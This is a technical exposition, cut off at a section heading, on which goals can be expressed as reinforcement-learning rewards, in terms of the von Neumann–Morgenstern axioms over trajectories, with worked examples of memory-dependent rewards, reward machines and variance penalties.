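# Goals that break the completeness, independence or continuity axioms over trajectories

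## Trajectories, lotteries and the four axioms

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal called the reward. The program's designer uses the reward to express what they want done. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a result from 1940s economics, identifies which goals a single number can express when the results of acting are uncertain. These goals must rank uncertain prospects in a way that satisfies four conditions: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Many reasonable-looking goals seem to break one of these. A designer may care more about the worst outcomes than about the average, want to cap an expected cost, forbid something regardless of the benefit, or hold that two values cannot be weighed against each other at all. How much of the reward framework still applies depends on which condition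 the goal breaks.

### Rewards, trajectories and lotteries

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, defines the basic terms. The *agent* learns and makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent observes the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a condition on the state, which must include all the information about the past that affects the future. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one run, often discounted so that later rewards count less.

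A *trajectory*, or history, is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. (The textbook also writes the rewards into it. To ask which goals a reward can express, one has to leave the rewards out at first and then see whether any choice of them fits.)

One of the textbook's examples is an office robot that collects empty cans on a rechargeable battery. It earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Suppose the battery is low and the robot has one decision left before the day ends. If it waits, someone brings it one can. If it searches, it finds two cans with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the battery dies before it finds any. There are three possible trajectories, and the two policies spread probability over them differently:

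| Policy | Two cans | One can | Rescue | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 |

A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories, so each row of the table describes one. A policy and an environment together produce a lottery. With the numbers in the table, an agent that maximises expected return will search. In an office where the battery lasts only seven times in ten, the same policy produces a different lottery, with an expected return of 0.5, and the agent does better by waiting.

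### Why "expected value" brings in utility theory

The *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, is that every goal or purpose comes down to maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards. The words "expected value" make this a strong claim. If the result of every action were certain, a goal would only need to rank trajectories, and any numbers that kept the ranking could represent it. When results are uncertain, a ranking is not enough. In the simplest case, from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), someone who ranks x above y and y above z has not yet settled whether they prefer y to an even chance of x or z.

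Averaging settles such questions by using the gaps between the scores. If three trajectories score 100, 36 and 0, an even chance of the best or the worst averages 50, which beats the middle one. Taking the square root of each score keeps the order the same (10, 6, 0), but the gamble now averages 5, so the middle trajectory wins. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Decision Making under Risk* also use square roots to show that two sets of numbers can rank all certain outcomes the same way and still represent very different preferences about lotteries. So anyone who expresses a goal as expected reward is committed to definite rates of exchange between chances of different trajectories, which the goal may not have.

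Economists studied this question first. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to the 1700s, when Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people maximise expected "utility" rather than expected money. Frank Ramsey gave the first axiomatic treatment in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later refined it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens the reward hypothesis to the expected utility hypothesis because each organised its field's thinking about goals.

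### The four axioms

$A \succsim B$ means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B according to some goal. If $A \succsim B$ holds but $B \succsim A$ does not, A is better, written $A \succ B$. If both hold, A and B are equally good, written $A \sim B$. The *mixture* $pA + (1-p)C$ is the lottery that plays A with probability p and C otherwise. This notation relies on the assumption, explicit in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, that only the final probabilities matter, not whether chance determines the outcome in one stage or several.

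*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries A and B, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. A person weighing two job offers, for example, must prefer one or find them equally good, and cannot call them incomparable. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, accepting the reward hypothesis therefore means giving up on goals with incomparable or incommensurable values.

*Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, remarks that no one will ever consider a preference that lacks this property, but then shows that the property is still restrictive. Suppose a person is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by less than some tiny amount, because they can't tell them apart. Applied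 repeatedly, transitivity then implies that the person is indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

Still, the goals that cause trouble for the reward hypothesis satisfy transitivity, and the disputes are about the other three axioms. A goal that gives each lottery a single score, such as its average minus a penalty for spread, is transitive because the ordering of numbers is transitive. A strict order of priorities is transitive too, and so is the rule that A is at least as good as B when A does at least as well on every one of several measures.

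*Independence.* For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

Someone who would rather eat Thai than Italian tonight should not switch to preferring Italian because a train strike might keep them at home with soup in either case. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend the independence axiom by imagining that the coin deciding between C and the chosen option has already landed but is still covered. If it landed on the side of C, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed on the other side, A is better. A is therefore also the better choice before the coin is uncovered. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes call independence an axiom of "dynamic consistency", meaning that the decision maker does not change their mind after the toss.

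The coin argument assumes that the value of what happens if the coin lands one way does not depend on what would have happened if it had landed the other way. Someone who cares about the spread of results across possible runs, or about giving two people equal chances, can coherently reject that assumption.

The independence axiom is an "if and only if" statement, and the theorem needs both directions. Some papers assume only the forward direction, *weak independence*, which says that if A is at least as good as B, it stays so after both are mixed with C in the same proportion. For example, a goal over just two trajectories, one good and one bad, might treat any chance of the good one, however small, as equal to having it for certain. This goal is complete and transitive and satisfies weak independence. But expected utility can't represent it, because a one-in-a-million chance of the good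 trajectory would need the same expected utility as the good trajectory for certain, which is impossible when the two trajectories have different utilities.

Independence is now the most disputed of the four axioms. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), it first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. Von Neumann and Morgenstern never mentioned it explicitly in their book, even in the third edition of 1953. Fishburn and Wakker say this omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952.

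*Continuity.* If $A \succ B \succ C$, then for some probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$. Suppose someone prefers seeing a film to staying home, and staying home to dying in a car crash. They still drive across town to see the film because a crash is unlikely enough. Continuity adds that at some probability of a crash, they would be indifferent between going and staying home. It therefore rules out any outcome so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs an ordinary benefit.

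### The theorem and why it holds

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that a preference over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, the *utility*, that gives each trajectory one number such that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_{\tau} A(\tau)\,u(\tau) \;\ge\; \sum_{\tau} B(\tau)\,u(\tau),$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under lottery A. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a proof that a computer has checked. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the theorem to agents, with a finite number of trajectories as the outcomes, and draws the consequence that gives the axioms their use as a diagnostic tool: if no utility function represents a preference, the preference must violate at least one of them.

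It is easy to show that preferences based on averages of u obey the axioms. Constructing u from the preferences is more interesting, and the robot example is enough to show how it works. Suppose the robot's designer ranks two cans above one can and one can above a rescue.

The construction begins with a best and a worst trajectory. Completeness and transitivity let us rank any finite set of trajectories from best to worst, and independence ensures that no lottery is better than the best trajectory or worse than the worst. Here two cans is the best trajectory and gets 1, and a rescue is the worst and gets 0.

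These two then define a scale of gambles, each giving two cans with probability p and a rescue otherwise. For the scale to work, a larger p has to be better, and independence guarantees that it is. For instance, the 0.6 gamble is equivalent to playing the 0.9 gamble with probability two thirds and accepting a certain rescue otherwise. The 0.9 gamble is better than a certain rescue, so by independence it is also better than this mixture.

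Continuity then gives a break-even probability at which the gamble ties with one can for certain. Denti derives this from completeness and a more basic version of continuity, which only rules out sudden jumps in preference as p changes. By completeness, at every p from 0 to 1, either the gamble is at least as good as one can or one can is at least as good as the gamble. The set of p where the first holds and the set where the second holds therefore cover the whole range. Because there are no jumps, each set includes its own endpoints, so the two sets must share a point, and the gamble ties with one can there. If the designer puts this point at 0.8, the utility of one can is 0.8.

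The last step is to show that a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Take an even chance of one can or two cans. Independence lets us replace "one can" in this lottery with the gamble that ties with it, which gives two cans with probability 0.8 and a rescue otherwise. The result is two cans with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 and a rescue with probability 0.1, the same lottery that searching produced. So the original lottery has utility 0.9, the average of 0.8 and 1. The same substitution works for any lottery, and since a larger chance of two cans is better, the lottery with the higher average is preferred.

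If there are infinitely many trajectories and no best or worst one, Denti does the construction between two fixed lotteries at a time and shows that the results are consistent with each other.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary, so u is unique only up to a shift and a positive change of scale. Multiplying the robot's utilities by 5 and subtracting 3 gives 2, 1 and −3, the textbook's returns. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7, for example, means nothing by itself. They treat rewards as notation for a preference, and hold that two utility functions mean the same thing when they produce the same ranking.

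A designer who is more cautious about rescues might put the break-even point at 0.95 instead of 0.8 without breaking any axiom. One can is then worth 1.75 on the textbook's scale, while searching still averages only 1.5, so the robot should wait.

To get from utilities to rewards takes one more step. Let h be the history so far and t the next action and observation. Bowling and colleagues pay the agent the change in utility,

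$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

and if the empty history has utility zero, these rewards add up along a run to the utility of the whole trajectory. In general such a reward is *history-dependent*: it may draw on everything that has happened so far in the run. A *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest observation and action, requires a fifth axiom.

### What goes wrong without each axiom

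Without completeness, the two sets of probabilities in the construction may leave a gap. For example, when p is between 0.7 and 0.9, the designer may have no view on whether the gamble is better than one can, worse or equally good. Then no single number represents the value of one can, though a range might. Robert Aumann's 1962 utility theory starts from such incomplete preferences. Without transitivity, the trajectories can't be put in order, and ties with the measuring rod no longer determine how two lotteries compare.

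Without continuity the break-even point can vanish. Imagine a designer for whom one can for certain beats every gamble with any chance of a rescue, yet two cans for certain beats one can. The utility of one can would have to be higher than every number below 1 and still be lower than 1, and no real number fits. (Melvin Hausner's version of the theorem, from 1953, drops continuity and uses several numbers in place of one.)

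Losing independence is a different kind of failure, because a single score can still rank every lottery. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes show that completeness, transitivity and the no-jumps form of continuity guarantee a continuous function that does this, but without independence the function may not be an average of the trajectories' scores. The notes illustrate the difference with three trajectories, where every lottery is a point in a triangle and lotteries that tie with one another form curves across it. Independence forces these curves to be straight, parallel lines. For the robot with a break-even point of 0.8, this means that shifting 10 percentage points of probability from one can to a rescue always lowers the lottery's value by as much as shifting 8 points from a rescue to two cans raises it, whatever the rest of the lottery looks like.

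If the lines bend, that rate of exchange depends on the rest of the lottery. The score then applies to the whole lottery and cannot be divided among its trajectories. This is a serious problem for a reward, because an agent experiences only one trajectory at a time, and a reward fixed in advance is the same for two cans whether success was nearly certain or unlikely.

### Goals that come before any environment

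Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over lotteries on finite histories. The designer states this preference before anyone has fixed an environment. A policy and an environment together produce a lottery over histories of each length, and one policy is better than another if, from some length onwards, its lottery is always preferred. As Abel and Ho note, the ranking of the two may flip back and forth for a long time before it settles. The histories can consist of what the agent observes or, in a variant of the framework, what the designer observes, which may be more.

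Stating goals in this way separates the specification of the reward from the mechanics of the environment, which helps when the environment is complex or unknown. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) lists this separation among the advantages of expected utility theory. This way of stating goals also rules out some preferences from the start. Bowling and colleagues discuss a two-state example in which a designer accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same lottery, so no goal stated in this way can rank one above the other.

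For the disputed goals, it matters more that the axioms apply to all lotteries, including mixtures that a given environment may never offer. A reward might therefore succeed by either of two standards. *Full recovery* means that one history-dependent reward reproduces the goal's entire ranking of lotteries in every environment. *One-environment recovery* requires only that a reward made for one known environment have an optimal policy that the goal also ranks best there.

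The designer who won't accept any risk of a rescue for an extra can shows how much these differ. This goal has no utility function, so full recovery is impossible. In the office with the 0.9 battery, though, returns of 2 for two cans, 1.75 for one and −3 for a rescue lead the robot to wait, as the designer wants. With a better battery that fails only once in a hundred searches, searching averages 1.95, so a robot with the same rewards searches even though the designer still wants it to wait.

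## Goals that keep the axioms and need only memory

The four axioms govern how a goal ranks lotteries, but they don't limit how a trajectory's utility depends on the events within it. A goal can satisfy all four and still have no Markov reward, because the value of the next step depends on what came before. Such goals need memory, while goals that break an axiom need something else.

### How much each standard asks

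One-environment recovery requires far less than full recovery. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just a desired policy that picks a single action in each state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. For instance, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate therefore prefer to ask whether a reward ranks all policies correctly. A learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to order the imperfect policies the learner might end up with.

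Ties further weaken one-environment recovery, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including whichever one the goal ranks best. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) more strictly require every policy that is optimal for the reward to be best for the goal. They also require the reward to work for all transition probabilities, since a learner does not know these in advance. Their condition falls between the two standards because the designer knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities.

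### What memory can and cannot repair

The history-dependent reward from Bowling and colleagues, $r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, achieves full recovery for any goal that satisfies the four axioms. The rewards along each trajectory add up to its utility, so each lottery's expected return equals its expected utility in any environment. However, the reward may need a complete record of the run, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

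Conversely, suppose a history-dependent reward achieves full recovery for a goal. Each trajectory then has a fixed return, and the goal ranks lotteries by their average return. Any such ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, so no history-dependent reward can achieve full recovery for a goal that breaks any of these axioms.

Extra memory can't change this. An augmented state summarizes the history, so a reward that depends on that state is a history-dependent reward, and the lotteries that the axioms apply to already range over complete histories. For example, even a complete log of the robot's day wouldn't let a reward fully recover the preferences of the designer who refuses any risk of a rescue.

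### The extra condition for a Markov reward

When can a reward do without the record? Bowling and colleagues answer with a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery that starts with transition t and continues with a history drawn from A. (Here t goes at the front, while in the history-dependent formula it goes at the end.) The axiom requires that each transition t have a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

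$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In other words, putting t in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference in their values by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the mixtures are 50/50, so an agent with equal chances of two histories doesn't care which of them has t added at the start.

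The proof that this gives a Markov reward takes a few lines. Let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history $\varepsilon$, which has utility zero. The four axioms supply a utility that averages over mixtures, so multiplying both sides by $1 + \gamma(t)$ gives

$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Since $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, writing $r(t)$ for $u(t)$ leaves

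$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

This is the ordinary recursion for a discounted return, in which the reward depends only on t. Conversely, if u obeys the recursion, then $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A)$ equals $r(t)$ for every A. Setting this expression for A equal to the same expression for B and rearranging recovers the axiom.

The discount may differ between transitions. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of zero can mark the end of an episode. By the recursion, doing t twice in a row has utility $r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$, so $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$ whenever $u(t)$ is not zero. Bowling and colleagues use this in an algorithm that finds the reward and discount for each transition from preferences about histories of at most two steps.

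The recursion also gives a quick test for goals that need memory:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Under a Markov reward, earlier events can shrink or close the gap in value between two futures, but cannot reverse their order. So no Markov reward expresses a goal that favours A over B after one past and B over A after another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh make a similar condition their axiom of *memorylessness*, under which A is at least as good as B exactly when $t \cdot A$ is at least as good as $t \cdot B$. Their version of the recursion allows any positive multiplier in place of the discount, even one above 1.

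### Goals that depend on a running total

A small change to the can-collecting robot's day produces a reversal. In the morning, people bring it either no cans or two cans, with equal probability. In the afternoon it can wait, which brings one more can for certain, or search, which finds three cans with probability 0.4 and none otherwise. The office looks the same in the afternoon whatever happened in the morning.

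One designer wants to maximize the probability of ending the day with at least three cans. Another wants to maximize the average square root of the total number of cans. The square root is *concave*, meaning each extra can adds less than the one before. Economists often use concave functions to model risk aversion.

| Morning cans | Afternoon choice | Probability of at least three | Average square root of total |
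|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | 0 | 1.000 |
| None | Search | 0.4 | 0.693 |
| Two | Wait | 1 | 1.732 |
| Two | Search | 0.4 | 1.743 |

The designer with the target wants the robot to search after an empty morning and wait after a good one. This succeeds with probability 0.7, and no policy that ignores the morning's result does better than 0.5. The designer with the square root wants the opposite, a safe choice after an empty morning and a gamble after a good one. Each goal is the average of a number assigned to each trajectory, so both satisfy the four axioms. But in both, the morning's result reverses the ranking of the afternoon's options, so neither goal can be expressed by a Markov reward.

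The remedy is to add the number of cans collected so far, c, to the state. If f is the function whose average the designer cares about, a transition that brings x more cans earns

$$f(c + x) - f(c).$$

For the target, f is 1 for three or more cans and 0 for fewer, so the robot earns 1 when its total reaches three. For the square root, the first can is worth 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. After a good morning, waiting earns 0.318 and searching earns 0.329 on average, so the robot searches. The reward is Markov once the state includes the total, and standard learning methods apply. The robot also has to see the total, because it could not act differently after different mornings if only the program that computes the reward kept count.

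Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) study this technique in general in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, and call the running total the agent's *stock*. (Researchers first developed the technique for tail averages, which are not expected utilities.) In one example, an agent should collect exactly three apples. They start its stock at −3, add 1 for each apple, and let $f(x) = -|x|$. The first three apples then give a reward of 1 each, and every further apple gives −1. If the stock starts at −1, the same agent collects exactly one apple. They also trained a neural network this way to play the Atari game Pong, and a single trained agent could finish with various scores they specified.

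They also prove that, even with the stock in the state, no reward is equivalent to an objective that is not an expected utility. This result fits the argument about memory and the axioms.

Discounting makes the bookkeeping harder. The later a reward arrives, the less it adds to the total, so the robot may need to know how much time has passed. Ávila Pires and colleagues rescale the stock at every step to allow for this, and their reward formula then works if, for some number $\alpha$ (below 1 when $\gamma$ is),

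$$f(\gamma c) = \alpha f(c) + (1-\alpha) f(0).$$

In a task with a fixed end, the square root passes this test, because $\sqrt{\gamma c} = \sqrt{\gamma}\sqrt{c}$. For the many functions that fail it, a designer can store two numbers, as Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder did in 2014: the discounted total so far and the discount that applies to the next reward.

### Why a concave function of return has no Markov reward

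Skalse and Abate prove a general version of the negative half of this result. Take two Markov rewards on the same states and actions, with the same discount $\gamma \geq 0.5$, and call their returns $G_1$ and $G_2$. If the two returns put all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$$

for some constants a and b, with b positive. The premise is only about the order of trajectories and does not mention lotteries. Yet the conclusion fixes the whole scale, apart from the shift and positive multiplication that utility theory always allows. So a designer who starts with one non-trivial Markov reward cannot find another whose return is the logarithm of the first return, or a power or exponential of it.

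Skalse and Abate don't know whether the theorem needs the condition on the discount, but they note that in practice the discount is usually at least 0.9. The threshold may be there because, with rewards of 0 and 1, the possible returns fill an interval without gaps only if the discount is at least 0.5. If there were gaps, it would be possible to change the scale nonlinearly without changing the order.

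The theorem is compatible with a reward that expresses risk aversion. The theorem's second reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas the square-root reward also depends on the running total. Once the state includes that total, the theorem's premise about all sequences of states and actions no longer fits, because most such sequences are impossible. For example, a robot can't go from two cans to nine by finding one more.

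Skalse and Abate themselves describe an exception of this kind. In an environment shaped like a tree, only one path leads to each state, and $G_2$ can be any transformation of $G_1$. Putting the whole history into the state turns every environment into a tree.

They reply to the tree example that the designer would have to know the environment in detail to construct the second reward, and that this reward would give different behaviour anywhere else. This is a good objection to a reward fitted to one tree. It doesn't apply to $f(c+x) - f(c)$, which needs only $f$ and the original reward, and which full recovery covers in every environment.

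### Exponential utility

One form of risk aversion doesn't even need the running total. *Exponential utility* scores a trajectory with return G as $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, where a larger positive α means more caution. Because the goal is the average of this score, it satisfies independence along with the other three axioms. If G is an undiscounted sum of rewards, putting a transition with reward $\rho$ in front of a history h gives

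$$u(t \cdot h) = 1 - e^{-\alpha \rho}e^{-\alpha G(h)} = \big(1 - e^{-\alpha \rho}\big) + e^{-\alpha \rho}\,u(h).$$

This is the Markov recursion with $1 - e^{-\alpha\rho}$ as the new reward and $e^{-\alpha\rho}$ as the discount. If the original reward is never negative, the discount never exceeds 1, and exponential utility satisfies temporal γ-indifference. A negative reward makes the discount greater than 1, which the more general form in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allows.

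The cans the robot collected in the morning multiply the term $e^{-\alpha G}$ by the same factor whether it waits or searches in the afternoon, so they cannot affect the choice. The robot should search if α is below about 0.195 and wait if α is higher. This is a drawback for a designer who thinks a gamble is more acceptable when the robot already has some cans. That designer needs a different function, and therefore needs memory.

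Skalse and Abate include exponential utility among the functions that Markov rewards cannot express. This is compatible with the result above, because Skalse and Abate use a single fixed discount for all transitions and apply the exponential to the discounted return. Because discounting makes later rewards count for less, the effective α for the rest of the run shrinks at each step, so the agent also needs to keep track of time.

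Dynamic programming finds a good policy by working from later decisions back to earlier ones. Ávila Pires and colleagues report a related 2024 result by Marthe and colleagues: in undiscounted problems with a fixed end, this method can optimise only linear and exponential functions of the return unless the state includes the stock.

When α is small, exponential utility ranks lotteries in nearly the same order as the mean return minus α/2 times the variance. A designer who wants less variable returns can therefore use it and still satisfy the independence axiom, which an explicit variance penalty violates.

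### Choices that depend on other choices

Some goals need a record of past actions instead of past rewards. David Abel and colleagues gave an example in 2021, and Bowling and colleagues call this type of goal *entailment*. An environment has two states with the same two actions in each, and the designer accepts only policies that choose different actions in the two states. The right action in the second state is therefore the one the agent did not take in the first. The ranking of the actions again depends on the past, so no Markov reward can express the goal.

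The failure also shows up among optimal policies. Suppose a Markov reward made both acceptable policies optimal. Then both actions would be optimal in each state, so a policy that chose action 1 in both states would also be optimal, although the designer rejects it. In this entailment example, it is enough to remember what the agent did in the other state and reward it for doing something different. The other example depends on a state the agent never reaches, which is a question about what counts as an outcome.

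A combination of several goals can need memory even if none of them needs it alone. In an example by Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5 per step, and work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. The agent's utility is the sum of the two discounted totals:

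| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent repeats the calculation the next day, playing once more before working will again look best, so it keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst plan in the table. In the reversal test, playing once and then working beats working throughout (3.20 against 3.00), but after a first step of play the order reverses (3.18 against 3.20).

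Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each objective satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is *dynamically consistent*, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's. Suppose also that the combined preference is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. If the discount rates can differ, no combined Markov preference satisfies the same conditions.

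The repair adds one weight per objective to the state. At each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount and divides by a common discount. With a common discount of 0.9, the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.56 after one step, while the weight on work stays at 1. A second day of play before starting work is then worth 2.98, compared with 3.00 for starting work at once, so the agent keeps to its plan. When the discounts are constant, the weights depend only on the number of steps so far, so a step counter can replace them.

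Pitis does not think consistency is always desirable. Consistency lets the initial preferences control everything that follows, which is awkward if an agent serves people whose preferences change, or several generations of people. As a compromise, Pitis proposes letting the influence of past weights fade gradually.

### Reward machines and endless runs

Counting to one, or remembering the last action, takes only a few bits of memory. A *reward machine* is a standard way to add this memory. It has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, a rule that updates the memory after each transition, and a rule that sets the reward from the memory and the latest transition. A reward machine with a single memory state is a Markov reward.

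*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The machine needs three memory states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. If the run ends, the machine can give a reward of 1 on the first visit, −1 on the second and 0 after that, which again follows the change-in-utility formula.

Researchers often write such goals in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "eventually reach the depot", "never enter the stairwell" or "visit the charger infinitely often". The wider class of *ω-regular* goals includes every goal that LTL can express. The aim is to maximise the probability that an endless run satisfies the goal. This probability is an expected utility, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so maximising it satisfies the four axioms.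 But an endless run has no last step at which the sum of rewards must equal the utility.

Discounting can make a robot choose the wrong route even when the goal is as simple as "eventually reach the depot". Suppose a quick route succeeds with probability 0.9 and a slow route always succeeds but takes 20 steps. If the robot earns 1 on arrival and the discount is 0.9, the slow route is worth 0.12, so the robot takes the quick one. A discount of 0.999 fixes this, but if the slow route takes 200 steps, it is worth 0.82 and the robot again takes the quick one. Alur and colleagues prove that for some LTL goals no discounted reward machine works for all transition probabilities, even when the states and actions are fixed.

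Even with unlimited memory, a reward could not fully recover the goal of visiting the charger infinitely often. Suppose a history-dependent reward had running sums that approached 1 on every run that visits the charger infinitely often, and 0 on every other run. The robot could then visit the charger until the sum passes 2/3, stay away until it falls below 1/3, and repeat this forever. This run visits the charger infinitely often, so its sum should approach 1, but it keeps rising above 2/3 and falling below 1/3. The proof that the four axioms always yield a history-dependent reward covers only finite histories, so it does not apply to this goal.

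Average reward per step can succeed where a sum fails, but it also needs memory. In a version of the petrol example with two states, home and the station, any successful policy visits the station once and then stays at home forever. The trip doesn't affect the long-run average, so with a Markov reward the average equals the reward for staying at home, as it does for a car that never leaves. A reward machine separates the two by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count of station visits is exactly one. A successful car then averages 1, and a car that never leaves home averages 0.

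*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that such a machine exists for every ω-regular goal. The construction combines the environment's states with those of an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal, then finds regions where the agent can stay forever while satisfying the goal. A reward of 1 for every step in such a region is not enough, because if the region contains both the charger and a corridor, the robot could circle in the corridor forever and get the full average reward without ever charging. The machine therefore selects loops with one prescribed action in each state, and gives the full average only to runs that eventually stay in such a loop.

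The guarantee holds for all transition probabilities, but it falls short of full recovery because it covers only the optimal policies and not the ranking of the others. No learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a fixed number of steps for these goals, although the 2024 paper gives one that converges in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems.

Later work extends the machines. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a more expressive kind, whose memory can change at random or in more than one permitted way. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) attaches numerical rewards to the automaton, so that an agent can pursue a logical goal and a reward together. In one experiment, an agent learned to keep patrolling while avoiding a hazard.

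The designer has to know the environment's states and actions to do the translation to average reward. A machine that takes only labels as input, such as "at a petrol station", could be used in any environment with those labels, but Alur and colleagues proved that for some LTL goals no average-reward machine of that kind preserves the optimal policies.

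## Variance penalties and the independence axiom

Exponential utility favours steady results without breaking independence, but a designer may still prefer a variance penalty because it expresses the preference for steadiness directly. Investors have used variance penalties since Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolios. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an engineering example in which a manufacturer depositing material on a surface may want to deposit as much as possible while keeping its components similar to each other.

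### A can left on the floor

Suppose the can-collecting robot's goal is the mean return minus 4 times its variance:

$$V = E[G] - 4\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

In the morning, someone brings the robot one can or none, with equal probability. In the afternoon, the robot chooses whether to pick up another can. Let X be the morning's reward and Y the afternoon's, so G = X + Y. The history with one can in the morning and none in the afternoon is written (1,0).

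| Afternoon policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick up | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Never pick up | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Opposite of the morning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same as the morning | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The best policy is to do the opposite of whatever happened in the morning. After a good morning, the robot leaves a can on the floor so that its total stays at 1.

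Now suppose the morning's can is certain. Neither afternoon choice has any variance, so picking up the second can scores 2 and leaving it scores 1, and the goal ranks (1,1) above (1,0). With a random morning, "always pick up" is an even mixture of (1,1) and (0,1), while "opposite" is an even mixture of (1,0) and (0,1). The goal ranks the second mixture higher, so mixing both options with (0,1) reverses their order, which violates even weak independence.

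No utility function over histories fits both rankings. The first requires u(1,1) > u(1,0). The second requires

$$\tfrac12 u(1,0) + \tfrac12 u(0,1) > \tfrac12 u(1,1) + \tfrac12 u(0,1),$$

which simplifies to u(1,0) > u(1,1).

Variance penalties can violate the independence axiom because of the formula for variance, $\mathrm{Var}(G) = E[G^2] - (E[G])^2$. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out, both expectations are linear in the probabilities, but the square of the second is not. How much a trajectory adds to the variance therefore depends on the mean, and so on all the other trajectories that might have happened.

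The goal also gives "always pick up" a lower score than "opposite", even though "always pick up" never gives a lower total and gives a higher one half the time. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker with this goal who has had unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses. An agent whose utility increases with the return, as exponential utility does, would never leave the can. An investor therefore has a good reason to avoid a large variance penalty. The problem matters less for the factory, where an oversized component may be a defect.

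### Why memory does not restore independence

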